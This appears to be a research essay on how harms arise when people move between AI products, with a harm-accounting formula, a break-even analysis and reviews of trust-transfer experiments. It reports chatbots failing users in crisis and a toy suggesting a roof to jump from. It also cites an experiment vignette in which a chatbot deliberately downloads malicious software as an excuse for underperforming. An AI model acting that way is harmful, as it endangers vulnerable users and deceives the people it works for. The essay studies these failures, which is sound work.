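# Evaluating harms that arise when users move between AI products

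## How habits travel from one AI product to another

Companies and researchers usually test the safety of AI products one at a time, but people can switch between products or use several at once, and some harms may depend on that movement. Suppose a fifteen-year-old uses a general-purpose chatbot for homework and, over a few months, starts telling it about a bad year at home. One night she writes that she can't see the point of going on. The chatbot replies gently, asks whether she is safe and gives her the number of a crisis line. She learns that this is a good place to say such things. In the spring she moves to a companion service (a chatbot product for friendship, romance or emotional support) because a friend likes it. She writes the same things there. The replies are warm and attentive, but they agree that nothing will get better and never mention anyone who could help.

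Evaluators testing the two chatbots separately would have found nothing wrong with the first. They would have found the second chatbot's bad replies, but not the reason she was confiding in it so freely in her first week.

The girl is invented, but the gap between her two chatbots is realistic. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested six publicly available products with the same simulated users in the same suicidal crises. One language model played six characters, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl, and another graded the 960 conversations against a list of harmful and protective behaviours. Crisis-referral coverage was 5.4% on the companion apps (Character.AI and Replika) and 82.9% on the general-purpose chatbots. With the teenage characters, at the stage of suicidal thoughts without a plan, the companion apps averaged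 10.6 harmful behaviours per conversation and the general-purpose chatbots 4.2. None of the simulated users moved between products or had a history on another one, so the figures indicate how much the girl's two chatbots may differ, but not whether moving between them has an effect of its own.

### Models, products and evaluations

Companies often use one name for a model and for the product around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable boundary. In today's AI, a model, such as GPT-4o, consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that uses them. An AI system adds an interface, through which people send input and receive output, and the configuration that connects the parts. The system also includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer gives the model alongside the user's messages)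 and any database the model draws on for its answers. A product, such as ChatGPT, is a system that a company offers to users.

Safeguards are measures that lower the chance of harm, such as content filters, crisis messages and age checks. They can be part of a model or of the product built on it. If developers train a model to refuse certain requests, that tendency largely carries over to products that use the model, whereas an age check has to be built into the product. The essay *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where it is used.

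Two products can share a model and differ in safety. Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore toymaker FoloToy, ran on GPT-4o, according to the OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025). OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reports that testers from PIRG, an American consumer group, got the bear to explain how to find and light matches and to talk in depth about sex. It also reports that OpenAI then suspended FoloToy's access for breaking its policies. A toy's failures alone don't show how much the model contributed and how much the maker did. A Shanghai court faced the same problem with AlienChat, a companion app whose two developers argued that its explicit content came from a third-party model. The court convicted them in September 2025. Sun and colleagues report that it looked to the developers' own choices,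 including the system prompt and the safety settings.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond in potentially harmful conversations and how much the product affects their behaviour. A separate model played a user absorbed in conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and two research assistants graded every reply for eight behaviours, including flattery, pushback and referral to outside help. Half of the conversations took place in ChatGPT and half through the API, which lets other software call a model. GPT-4o referred the user to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. With GPT-5, the overall difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, with somewhat worse behaviour in ChatGPT. The figure of 40 is a loose estimate because each condition had only 14 conversations, and the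 comparison relies on OpenAI's statement that the underlying models match. Still, the results suggest that GPT-4o's safety depends on whether people use it in ChatGPT or through the API.

Most evaluations test one model or product and do not look at what its users do on others. For instance, Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested Replika with five invented users and acknowledge that their results describe one platform at one point in time. Liao and colleagues compare several products, but they too test each one separately, without looking at how people use them together. Even calls for a broader view tend not to cover use across products. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, asks regulators to look past the model to its "ecosystem", meaning the institution that deploys it, with its incentives and oversight,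 rather than the other products that the same people use.

### Three routes to harm

Users migrate when they move some or all of their use from one product to another, by choice or because they lost access. If the girl keeps using the first chatbot for homework but discusses her troubles only with another, she has partly migrated. Migration can lead to harm in three ways, which require different evidence.

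Displacement occurs when people move to another AI product because a company or a law has restricted, changed or closed the first one. Character.AI's withdrawal of open-ended chat from under-18s is an obvious case to examine, and in *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Frances and Noorily describe rival companies as "more daring and less scrupulous". *Technically Love* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts about romance with AI, documents a motive for leaving. Users of Character.AI and Replika complained bitterly when they thought the filters had tightened, though their complaints don't show that they left. Displacement can harm even users who formed no attachment or habits in the first product, if the alternative has weaker safeguards. The measure that made the first product safer is then part of the cause.

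Carry-over is a habit, expectation or level of trust that a person forms on one product and that shapes what they do on the next. It can happen even when nobody has restricted anything. The girl left because of a friend's recommendation, and she is at risk because she brings the trust that the first chatbot earned to one that has not earned it. To show carry-over, a researcher would have to compare people who moved from a careful chatbot to the careless one with similar people who started on the careless one. If both groups confide in it equally, the first chatbot had no effect on how much people confide.

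Spillover, the broadest of these terms, covers any effect that using one product has on behaviour on another. Carry-over is spillover from the old product to the new one. Harm can also arise in the other direction, when using the new product changes behaviour on the old one. Suppose the girl uses both chatbots. After some weeks with a companion that never disagrees with her, she may find the first chatbot's crisis message cold and stop telling it things, or learn to phrase them so that the message does not appear. The first chatbot's safeguards would then protect her less, even though its developers had changed nothing and would get the same good results if they repeated their tests.

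### Four habits that might travel

Emotional disclosure is the most obvious candidate for a habit that travels between products. For someone used to confiding in a chatbot, warmth is the natural sign that a new one deserves the same trust, but it seems to be a poor one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, gave each of four chatbots the same message from a distressed person injured in a fight, 30 times in writing and 30 times by voice. All four advised medical care in every written reply. By voice, Claude and Gemini did so 25 times, GPT 21 times and Grok 10 times. Yet Grok expressed sympathy in all 30 of its spoken replies, so a user who went by tone would have noticed no difference between those that advised medical care and those that did not. The study used a single message and measured the chatbots' advice, not what people did afterwards, but it suggests that users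 could keep trusting a new chatbot when they shouldn't, because it sounds as sympathetic as the old one but omits advice that protected them.

A second habit is relying on answers without checking them. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *Ask ChatGPT*, list overreliance among the risks to individual users, along with hallucination, the production of fluent false statements. A student whose school provides a tutoring tool that calls a model through its API might stop checking its answers because they are nearly always right, then use the same company's chatbot at home without checking its answers either. The chatbot may be less accurate. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), every system tested was less accurate on average across nine benchmarks through its chat interface than through its API. The mean gap was 3.4 percentage points, which few students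 would notice, but it reached 19 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about ambiguous pronouns.

People may also carry over the habit of sharing private data. Someone who has pasted medical letters into a chatbot with strict privacy terms may do the same on a companion app without reading its terms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites a companion app whose users formed romantic attachments to the chatbot. In some cases, these attachments were used to collect users' personal data or sell them services. Returning to the safer product doesn't undo the harm, because users can find it difficult to remove sensitive disclosures from the app they left. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) discusses this difficulty in connection with teenagers and companion chatbots.

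The last habit is treating the absence of a refusal as a sign that something is safe. Regular users may develop it because mainstream chatbots refuse many dangerous requests or attach a warning. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) describes a tester who posed as a child and asked Miko 3, a toy robot, for a good place to jump from. The toy suggested the roof or a window and added a reminder to "be safe". A child who is used to being told no could take that reminder as permission to jump if they were careful.

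No one in these cases observed a user carrying a habit from one product to another. The sources establish that the products users move to differ from the ones they leave and that the habits are plausible, but the transfer itself is an inference.

### When movement helps

The same reasoning equally supports the opposite conclusion, that habits from one product can protect people when they use another. A girl who has seen a careful reply to distress can compare the companion's replies with it, and she may still have the number of the crisis line. A student who caught his first chatbot in a confident error may check everything the next one tells him. Someone who expects refusals may be alarmed when a toy recommends the roof, and put it away. Even the habit of confiding can help. A teenager who first described her despair to a poor companion app may then describe it to a chatbot that directs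 her to help, which she might never have done otherwise.

Users may also move to a safer product. Liao and colleagues found at least five instances of harmful behaviour in 76.7% of conversations with Replika, 16.7% with GPT-5.5 and 10.0% with Claude Sonnet 5. On this measure, a user who left Replika for either of the other two would be much better off. But the figure for Grok 4.3, also a general-purpose chatbot, was 82.5%, so a product's label doesn't show whether moving to it would be safer. Replacing the model inside a product can also reduce harm. In ChatGPT, Kirgis and colleagues found about three times as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o as from its successor, GPT-5. Companies sometimes fix a harmful product, as FoloToy did when it changed Kumma after an internal safety audit (The National, 2025).

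Whether a habit such as confiding is good or bad depends on how well it suits the product the person moves to. There is no reason to presume that bad fits outnumber good ones.

### Two kinds of portfolio

If harm depends on users moving between products, one response is a cross-product assessment, which would estimate the total harm across the products a population uses, including the effects of those moves. Such an assessment needs a portfolio, a group of products to assess together. It is easy to confuse a company portfolio, which contains one firm's products, with a market portfolio, which contains all the available products of a given kind, whoever makes them.

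The choice between a company portfolio and a market portfolio determines which moves are visible. Someone who switches from typing to speaking within ChatGPT stays inside OpenAI's company portfolio, and OpenAI could in principle follow the change in its own records. Someone who goes from ChatGPT to Replika leaves that portfolio, and OpenAI sees only that an account has become inactive. Kumma, a teddy bear, is harder to place because OpenAI supplied the model and another firm sold the toy. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports PIRG's complaint that leading AI companies do little to police the developers who pay for their models, so models meant only for adults can reach children inside toys. A company portfolio that left out those developers' products would miss such toys, and a market portfolio of "chatbots" might miss them too if it didn't include toys.

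Under either meaning, the case for looking beyond a single product depends as much on users as on chatbots. It depends on how many users move, where they go, what they bring with them, and how much worse the new product is.

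## What a test of one product can and cannot measure

Researchers who study tobacco and illegal drugs have a simple formula for the harm that a behaviour does to a population. In the National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter on tobacco policy that credits the formula to MacCoun and Reuter, total harm is the harm of each use, multiplied by how much each user uses and by the number of users. For an AI product, the last two factors multiply to give hours of use. Because people use several products, an assessor has to add up the harm across all of them:

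H = Σ tⱼ × rⱼ(hⱼ)

Here tⱼ is the number of hours people spend on product j, rⱼ is the harm per hour there, and hⱼ is the habits they arrive with. The harm can be anything an assessor can count, such as conversations in which a chatbot encourages self-harm. The formula includes habits because of carry-over, since the same poor replies to a crisis may do more harm to someone who arrives ready to confide.

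An evaluation of product A alone estimates A's harm rate among the users the testers recruit or simulate. The company can usually add A's hours of use from its own records. Neither source covers the hours people spend on other products, the harm rates there, or how habits formed on one product change the harm rate on another, including A.

These gaps matter mainly because a safeguard on A can change other things too. The National Academies warn that the factors in the formula can affect one another. When a product seems less dangerous, more people may start using it, fewer may quit and some may use it more heavily. A safeguard on a chatbot can instead cause displacement if users find the safer version less useful or less pleasant.

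### A worked example

In this invented example, people use product A for 1,000 hours and 2 harmful incidents occur. The company adds a safeguard that halves the rate, but some users dislike it and use A for 200 fewer hours. They spend 120 of those hours on product B, which has 10 incidents per 1,000 hours, and don't use AI for the other 80. Product A now has 0.8 incidents in 800 hours, and the 120 hours on B add another 1.2. The total is 2.0, the same as before.

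| | Incidents on A | Incidents in the hours moved to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| After, if B has 10 incidents per 1,000 hours | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| After, if B has 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| After, if arrivals' habits raise B's rate from 10 to 12 | 0.8 | 1.44 | 2.24 |

The safeguard looks equally successful on A in the last three rows, although the total stays level in one, falls in another and rises in the third. Testing B separately would partly help, because an assessor who knew B's rate and how many hours had moved there could calculate the effect of displacement. But if the testers of B used people with no history on A, they would measure a rate of 10 and put the total at 2.0, although carry-over had raised the actual total to 2.24.

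The example leaves out B's existing users, on the assumption that the newcomers do not affect them. It also treats the 80 hours that people no longer spend on AI as harmless, which may be wrong for someone who has nobody else to talk to. An assessor could allow for this by assigning a harm rate to "no product". The fivefold gap between A and B is plausible, since Replika did about 4.6 times as badly as GPT-5.5 on one of Liao and colleagues' measures.

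The assumption that the people who leave are typical users is less realistic. Suppose instead that they account for half of A's incidents before the safeguard, or 1.0 in 200 hours, which is two and a half times the average rate. After they leave, the safeguard halves the remaining 1.0 to 0.5, and the company's figures look even better. But if the same people also run two and a half times the average risk on B, their 120 hours there produce 3.0 incidents, and the total rises to 3.5. This case deserves as much attention as the simpler one, because the people most likely to leave over a crisis message or a content filter may well be those who trigger it most often.

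Prescription painkillers may be a real example of this pattern. According to *Dynamics of combatting market-driven epidemics*, people who misused OxyContin turned to illicit opiates when they could no longer get prescriptions or when a new formulation made the drug harder to misuse. Consumption of prescription opioids fell after 2011, but opioid-related deaths did not, so anyone who looked only at prescriptions would have seen a success. However, *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the findings on whether the restrictions caused the move to heroin as mixed. It cites research that dates the switch to before 2010, and so before most of the restrictions and reformulations. With chatbots too, harm on a second product could rise at the same time as controls on the first without the controls being the cause.

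### The break-even condition

The example happens to sit exactly at the point where the safeguard makes no difference to total harm. To find that point in general, let T be the hours of use on A before the safeguard and r its harm rate. The safeguard cuts the rate by a fraction s, and a fraction m of the hours moves away. Of the hours that leave, a fraction d goes to B, where the harm rate for these arrivals is q. Harm before the safeguard is T × r. Harm afterwards is

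T × (1 − m) × r × (1 − s) + T × m × d × q

The first term is what remains on A and the second is what the move adds on B. The safeguard reduces total harm if this sum is smaller than T × r. Dividing both sides by T and collecting the terms in r gives

m × d × q < r × (s + m × (1 − s))

and dividing by m gives the condition in its most useful form:

d × q < r × (s/m + 1 − s)

The left side is the harm that occurs elsewhere for each hour that leaves A, and the right side is the harm prevented on A for each hour that leaves. In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 10 and the right side is 2 × (2.5 + 0.5), so both equal 6 incidents per 1,000 hours. If people can go to several products, the left side becomes the sum of d × q over all of them.

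The result depends heavily on how many people leave. If only 5% of the hours left A instead of 20%, B would need more than 35 incidents per 1,000 hours for total harm to rise. If the company closes A altogether, m is 1, the strength of the safeguard no longer matters, and total harm rises as soon as d × q exceeds r. With 60% of the hours going to B, this happens when B has just over 3.3 incidents per 1,000 hours. A closure or ban can therefore increase total harm even when the alternatives are far less dangerous than they would have to be for a mild safeguard to do so.

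Research on car safety suggests one reason few people may leave a chatbot that adds a safeguard. The National Academies describe an early study which found that people drove safer cars so carelessly that the benefit disappeared. Later research mostly contradicted this, finding that people did speed more but deaths and injuries still fell. They also quote a finding that drivers show no measurable reaction to safety measures they cannot see. By analogy, a safeguard that changes only a chatbot's rare dangerous replies should cause few users to leave, while one that interrupts ordinary conversations could cause many to leave. The analogy is loose, since a driver who dislikes seat belts can't easily switch to a car without them.

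Tobacco researchers have made break-even calculations for the reverse problem, in which a safer product attracts people who would otherwise have used nothing. *Relative Risk Perceptions between Snus and Cigarettes in a Snus-Prevalent Society* cites a modelling study of snus, a smokeless tobacco, which estimated that 14 to 25 ex-smokers would have to take up snus for every smoker who switched to it before it did net harm. The ratio is high because snus is much less dangerous than cigarettes. Nobody can yet make an equally firm calculation for chatbots, because both the harm rates and the number of users who move between products are uncertain.

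### Where the departing hours go

The fraction d is called a diversion ratio. It is the share of the use leaving one product that goes to a given alternative. In the example, 120 of the 200 hours go to the alternative, so d is 0.6. Economists use diversion ratios to judge how closely products compete, and the best experimental estimates for free online services come from experiments on social media.

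In *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (2026), Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues offered randomly chosen users money to spend less time on Facebook or Instagram and tracked their phones to see what they did instead. Of the time people cut from Facebook, 39% went to activities away from their devices and only 6% to Instagram and Snapchat, the services most like it. Games received more of Facebook's lost time than any other kind of app. YouTube gained the most time from Instagram, and 29% of Instagram's lost time went offline. Meta did not fund the paper, but the economists worked for Meta in an antitrust case where evidence that it had many competitors helped the company.

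*Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy* (Aridor, 2025) reports a similar result from an independent experiment. When Instagram or YouTube was blocked on their Android phones, participants moved to several categories of app and also to activities away from their devices. Kellogg Insight's *If Your Favorite App Disappeared, How Would You Spend That Time?* (2023) reports that about 400 students took part and that the block lasted one or two weeks. Those who lost Instagram spent 27 minutes less on their phones each day, and those who lost YouTube spent 44 minutes less.

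These results are a reason not to assume that people who leave one companion chatbot go to another. They might spend much of that time on games, videos or offline activities, which would make d small and most safeguards beneficial. But diversion between chatbots may be higher than these experiments suggest. Goodman and colleagues paid people to cut back, and people who accept money to use Facebook less may give up the minutes they value least. Someone who loses a chatbot they confide in may look for another confidant, because a game is a poor substitute. Diversion could therefore be low on average but high among the most vulnerable users.

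There is little direct evidence on AI. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where apps buy access to language models, and found that some new models mainly attracted new users while others took use from competing models. App developers choose these models, so the pattern may be different when people choose an AI to talk to. Surveys can count people who switch. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), for example, found that 14 of 45 Claude users had switched to it. But calculating a diversion ratio also requires knowing how many hours people stopped spending on the old product and what else they did with that time. Researchers have come closer to measuring this for adult sites, where new laws made it possible to measure where visitors went.

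### Do people move towards safety?

There is a serious theoretical argument that movement between products should reduce harm. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, define total risk much like the sum above. For each group of people and each service, they multiply the group's size, the share of its use that goes to the service, and its average loss there, then add up the results. They also allow for a "null learner" for people who opt out. They prove that total risk never rises from one round to the next if people shift their use towards services that work better for them and each service adjusts to serve its current users better. In their simulations, adding more services lowered total risk further, although some groups ended up worse off.

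The proof relies on a model in which people move to reduce the same loss that the researchers add up. This is reasonable for a music recommender, where users notice bad recommendations and there is little other harm. It is much less reasonable for a companion service. When a user leaves because of a content filter, total dissatisfaction may well fall along with their own, but the risk that the filter was there to prevent can rise. The model also assumes that people don't change as they move between services, so a group's loss on a service depends on the service's current settings and not on what its members used before.

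Even when people choose the product that works best for them, test results for individual products can be misleading. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three companies compete for users. Suppose 60% of users need the answer "yes" and 40% need "no", and the companies can't tell which users need which answer. Two companies answer "yes" to everyone and the third answers "no" to everyone. Each product is wrong for at least 40% of users, but every user can choose a product that gives them the right answer.

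Now suppose better data divides the users into two equal groups. In the first, 60% need "no", and in the second, 80% need "yes". The lowest error rate a single product could achieve falls from 40% to 30%. The three companies between them still offer both answers to the first group, but all three answer "yes" to the second, because none would gain by serving the minority. The 20% of that group who need "no", or 10% of all users, now have no product that gives them the right answer. Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same reversal in some simulations with image classifiers, and recommend that researchers and regulators evaluate methods with competing providers present.

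The example is about accuracy and involves neither habits nor unsafe products. It shows that the problem with testing products separately is not limited to displacement. A product's effect on the population depends on what the other products offer, even if everyone chooses well.

### People whom every model fails

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) introduced ecosystem-level analysis, the most developed method for studying products together, in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. They illustrate it with three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten great job candidates. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no offers. If each company rejects a different pair, everyone gets an offer. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases, so testing each hiring system separately would not reveal the difference.

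The method starts with a failure matrix, a table with a row for each person and a column for each system. A cell contains 1 if the system gets that person wrong and 0 if it gets them right. A row of all 1s is a systemic failure, meaning every available system fails that person. The researchers filled in these tables for 11 datasets, using answers that nine commercial systems from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft gave between 2020 and 2022. Three systems judged the sentiment of text, three recognised spoken commands and three labelled emotions in faces.

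In every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, their error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If those errors were independent, all three systems would have failed together in about 2.7% of cases, but they did so in 12.9%. Improving a single system did little to reduce these shared failures. On average, items that the other two systems also got wrong made up 27% of those a system could have improved on, but only 10% of those it did improve on. When Amazon's sentiment system became more accurate on one dataset, it corrected 78 shared failures and created 78 new ones.

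The same method can reveal unequal treatment that separate tests miss. In a comparison of two diagnostic models on photographs of skin lesions, both models failed on the same images of the darkest skin 8.2 percentage points more often than expected if their errors were independent. On the lightest skin, they failed together slightly less often than expected. The overlap between two dermatologists' errors did not differ significantly by skin tone.

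This is useful for people who face several models at once, such as applicants whose CVs go to many employers. It does not cover people who change as they move from one product to the next. Each row of the matrix contains one fixed input that every system receives. The columns run from the most accurate system to the least accurate, not in order of use, so the table cannot distinguish a person who used the careful chatbot before the careless one from someone who did the reverse. In the study, the rows were dataset items, such as recordings of spoken digits, which do not change after a system processes them. To include carry-over, researchers would need a separate entry for each history of use. Six products give 30 ordered pairs of first and second product, not counting longer histories or simultaneous use.

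The method also suits some problems better than others. Toups and colleagues treat one success as enough because a person whom one voice assistant misunderstands can switch to another. For someone in a suicidal crisis, one failure may be enough to cause the harm, and they may encounter that failure because they switched products. Researchers could adapt the matrix by counting rows with at least one failure instead of rows with only failures. For the spoken digits, that would raise the count from 12.9% to at least 47.2%, the error rate of the worst system. But it would overstate the danger if most people never used the worst product, so researchers would again need data on hours of use and movement between products.

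Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that auditors should examine how the parts of an AI system affect one another. In their example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's software classifies the case as a crisis, and a passing moment of stress ends in a formal report. Testing the language model alone would miss this, and testing only the finished chatbot might reveal the result but not the cause. The argument helps explain why a product's harm rate can differ from that of the model inside it. It concerns components within one system, whereas carry-over passes from one system to another through the user.

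*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. These models describe how populations grow, shrink and affect one another, so they account for change over time, which the failure matrix does not. Applying the models to people who move between chatbots would still require measuring how many move and what happens to them afterwards.

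### What a single-product test can still contribute

A test of one product can measure how often it gives bad replies and whether it creates habits that would be dangerous elsewhere. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use a chatbot for a month or go without it, then give everyone the same set of answers, some with planted errors, and compare how many answers each group checks. To measure dependence, they could take the chatbot away for a week and record how distressed people become and how hard they try to replace it. A product that made people stop checking answers, or left them unable to cope without it, would be a concern even if its own answers were excellent.

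Testers can also examine the product that users move to. They could give a companion service two sets of simulated users, one that confides from the first message and one that is cautious, and compare the harm rates. In the worked example, they would find that B's rate rises from 10 to 12 for trusting arrivals. They would still not know how many real users arrive with that trust, or whether they learned it from another product.

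None of these tests would measure where people go when they leave a product. Two chatbots could create equally strong dependence, yet users of one might turn to friends when they leave while users of the other turn to a carelessly designed companion app. Where people go depends partly on what else they already use. Kellogg Insight reports that the students who lost Instagram mostly turned to other apps they were using before. Aridor estimated that without such inertia, the share of time going to prominent social media and entertainment apps would have been about 30% lower. A test of Instagram alone could not have predicted where the students went, because it would not have recorded what else was on their phones.

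A company can still calculate its side of the break-even condition without outside data. If it introduces a safeguard for a random half of its users, it can compare the two halves and divide the number of incidents prevented by the hours of use lost. For product A, the result is 6 incidents prevented per 1,000 hours lost. To find out whether more or fewer than 6 incidents occur elsewhere during those hours, researchers have to follow the people who left.

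## Experiments on whether trust in one AI carries over to another

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied how people's trust in one machine spreads to others, mostly with machines much simpler than chatbots. Most of their experiments examine how one machine's failure affects people's trust in the others. For the fifteen-year-old with two chatbots, the danger is instead that she trusts the second because the first did well.

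### One faulty aid among several

Someone who supervises several automated aids can judge each one on its own record, which researchers call component-specific trust, or can let one aid's errors lower their trust in all of them, which is called system-wide trust. The early experiments found component-specific trust. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes work by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. One subsystem sometimes failed, and people lost trust in it but not in the other two.

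*Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009) found the opposite. Its 36 participants did a tracking task in a simulated drone flight while watching two gauges, each with an automated aid of a different reliability, and seemed to form a single estimate of reliability for the whole system. Keller and Rice's main paper on the subject is *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and that an unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one. With only two gauges, the unreliable aid was half the system, which made it easy to mistakenly judge the two aids together, but later experiments with four and eight gauges found the same effect. In the largest of these, false alarms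 spread more distrust than missed faults did.

Rice and colleagues also tested whether the effect appears when people only imagine a failure. They asked 94 people to picture a flight and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people reported less trust in the masks and in other equipment, such as the autopilot and the landing gear. A second experiment, with 120 people and a faulty fuel light in a rental car, had a similar result. The effect sizes were 0.37 and 0.33, measured as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by other factors. By convention, anything above 0.14 is large, but these two figures include the loss of trust in the device that failed, so they overstate how far distrust spread.

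Some of this spread may be reasonable. The same airline maintains the oxygen masks and the landing gear, so a fault in one is weak evidence of a fault in the other. Similarly, a user who catches one company's chatbot in an error has some reason to check that company's other products, and less reason to doubt a competitor's.

In their own experiment, Lopez and colleagues tested whether people judge aids separately when the aids seem like different characters. For just under an hour, 82 students controlled the lights in four rooms of a simulated house. All the lights worked for the first 12 rounds, but the living-room lights failed 40% of the time in the next 48. Half the students had one voice assistant for the whole house, and the others had a different one for each room. Trust in the living-room lights fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 47 to 21 points out of 100 with one voice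 and from 45 to 24 with four. Trust in the other rooms rose from about 46 to 65 with one voice, perhaps because the working rooms looked better by comparison, but did not change significantly with four. The effect size for this difference in pattern was 0.17.

The results for the students' behaviour were less clear. With one voice, the share of rounds in which they automated the working rooms rose from about 34% to 51%, while with four voices it stayed near 35%. This difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The experiment also had no group in which nothing failed, so it does not show that the failure caused the rise in trust. It does suggest that people judge assistants separately when they have different names and voices. A different appearance alone may not be enough for this, since in another experiment that Lopez and colleagues describe, people still showed system-wide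 trust towards four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape.

Lopez and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the conflicting results. Many of the studies that found system-wide trust put people under time pressure or gave them a second task, which would make it harder to keep track of each aid separately. Those studies were also short. Only three studies in this literature ran over several days, and all three are among the few that found component-specific trust. If people need time to learn how much to trust each aid, someone who has used two chatbots for months may distinguish between them better than a student who has used four aids for an hour.

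### Judging every AI by one

Experiments have mostly measured whether bad behaviour by one AI system damages the reputation of others. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and methods published in advance. In the first, 720 people read about a chatbot or human assistant that either deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind at work, or downloaded ordinary software and did its job. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely chatbot or human assistants in general were to act immorally. The bad chatbot raised the average rating for chatbots from 2.74 to 3.93, and the bad human raised the average for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The effect size was 0.13, and the two increases did not differ significantly.

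In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 people rated how likely AIs and humans in general were to behave immorally. Reading about a misbehaving AI raised the rating for all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, while reading about a misbehaving human barely changed the rating for all humans (4.15 instead of 4.05). The effect size for this asymmetry was 0.04, which is small to medium. Manoli and colleagues call this difference in how much opinions moved a double standard, but even after reading about the misbehaving AI, people thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave immorally.

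Nobody in these experiments used a chatbot or had to decide whether to rely on one. Other research comes closer to measuring reliance. Manoli and colleagues summarise 13 experiments by Longoni and others, with over 3,000 participants, in which an algorithm's mistake in a government welfare programme damaged opinions of other algorithms more than a human's mistake damaged opinions of other humans. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) uses a survey experiment to test whether watching one algorithm perform badly puts people off unrelated ones. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), which reviews that work, reports that participants became less willing to use the other algorithms.

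Distrust that carries over from one AI to another could make users more careful, but it could also harm them. For example, a teenager who has caught a companion service making things up may dismiss the crisis line number that a more reliable chatbot gives her.

A positive experience seems to spread less. In April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 220 people (*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, 2025). Some of them had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. Those who did became less afraid of that chatbot and enjoyed it more, but they also became more critical of its abilities. Their fear of AI in familiar uses such as medicine fell too, but their fear of more abstract or speculative uses did not, and their hopes for what AI could do for society did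 not change.

The two sets of results do not directly contradict each other, because deliberate sabotage is much more striking than a few minutes of ordinary chat, and ratings of immorality measure something different from fear or hope. Schmidt and colleagues' study is closer to the fifteen-year-old's case because its participants used a real chatbot that caused no harm. However, she has been using her first chatbot for months, and she moves to another chatbot, which resembles the first far more than an AI system for medicine or recruitment does.

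### Learning to trust through use

Biswas and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of beliefs carrying over, although their 240 participants used only one AI. Participants completed three tasks in random order, which were checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten questions. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. The AI's scripted answers were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

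People carried some of their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher someone rated its accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3 points higher at the start of the next. Expecting the AI to be right also led people to let it answer more often. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational response, which seems too strict, since a system's performance on one task can be some evidence about its performance on another. People have less reason to carry their beliefs over to a new chatbot from a different company, but the experiment did not test whether they would still do so.

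In *Effects of Prior Experience, Gender, and Age on Trust*, Law, van As and Følstad studied people's trust in a chatbot that was new to them. They had 251 people spend about six minutes with the customer service chatbot of an invented bank. People who described themselves as regular, willing users of such chatbots gave it an average trust score of 5.13 out of 7, compared with 3.71 for those at the other end of the scale, an effect size of 0.158. But the number of times people had used chatbots before made no significant difference. If experience had built the trust, frequent users should also have trusted the chatbot more. People's descriptions of themselves may instead reflect a general liking for chatbots, and because everyone answered these questions after the session, a good session could have influenced their answers. When the chatbot failed at one task, people trusted it less for that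 task but not for the next.

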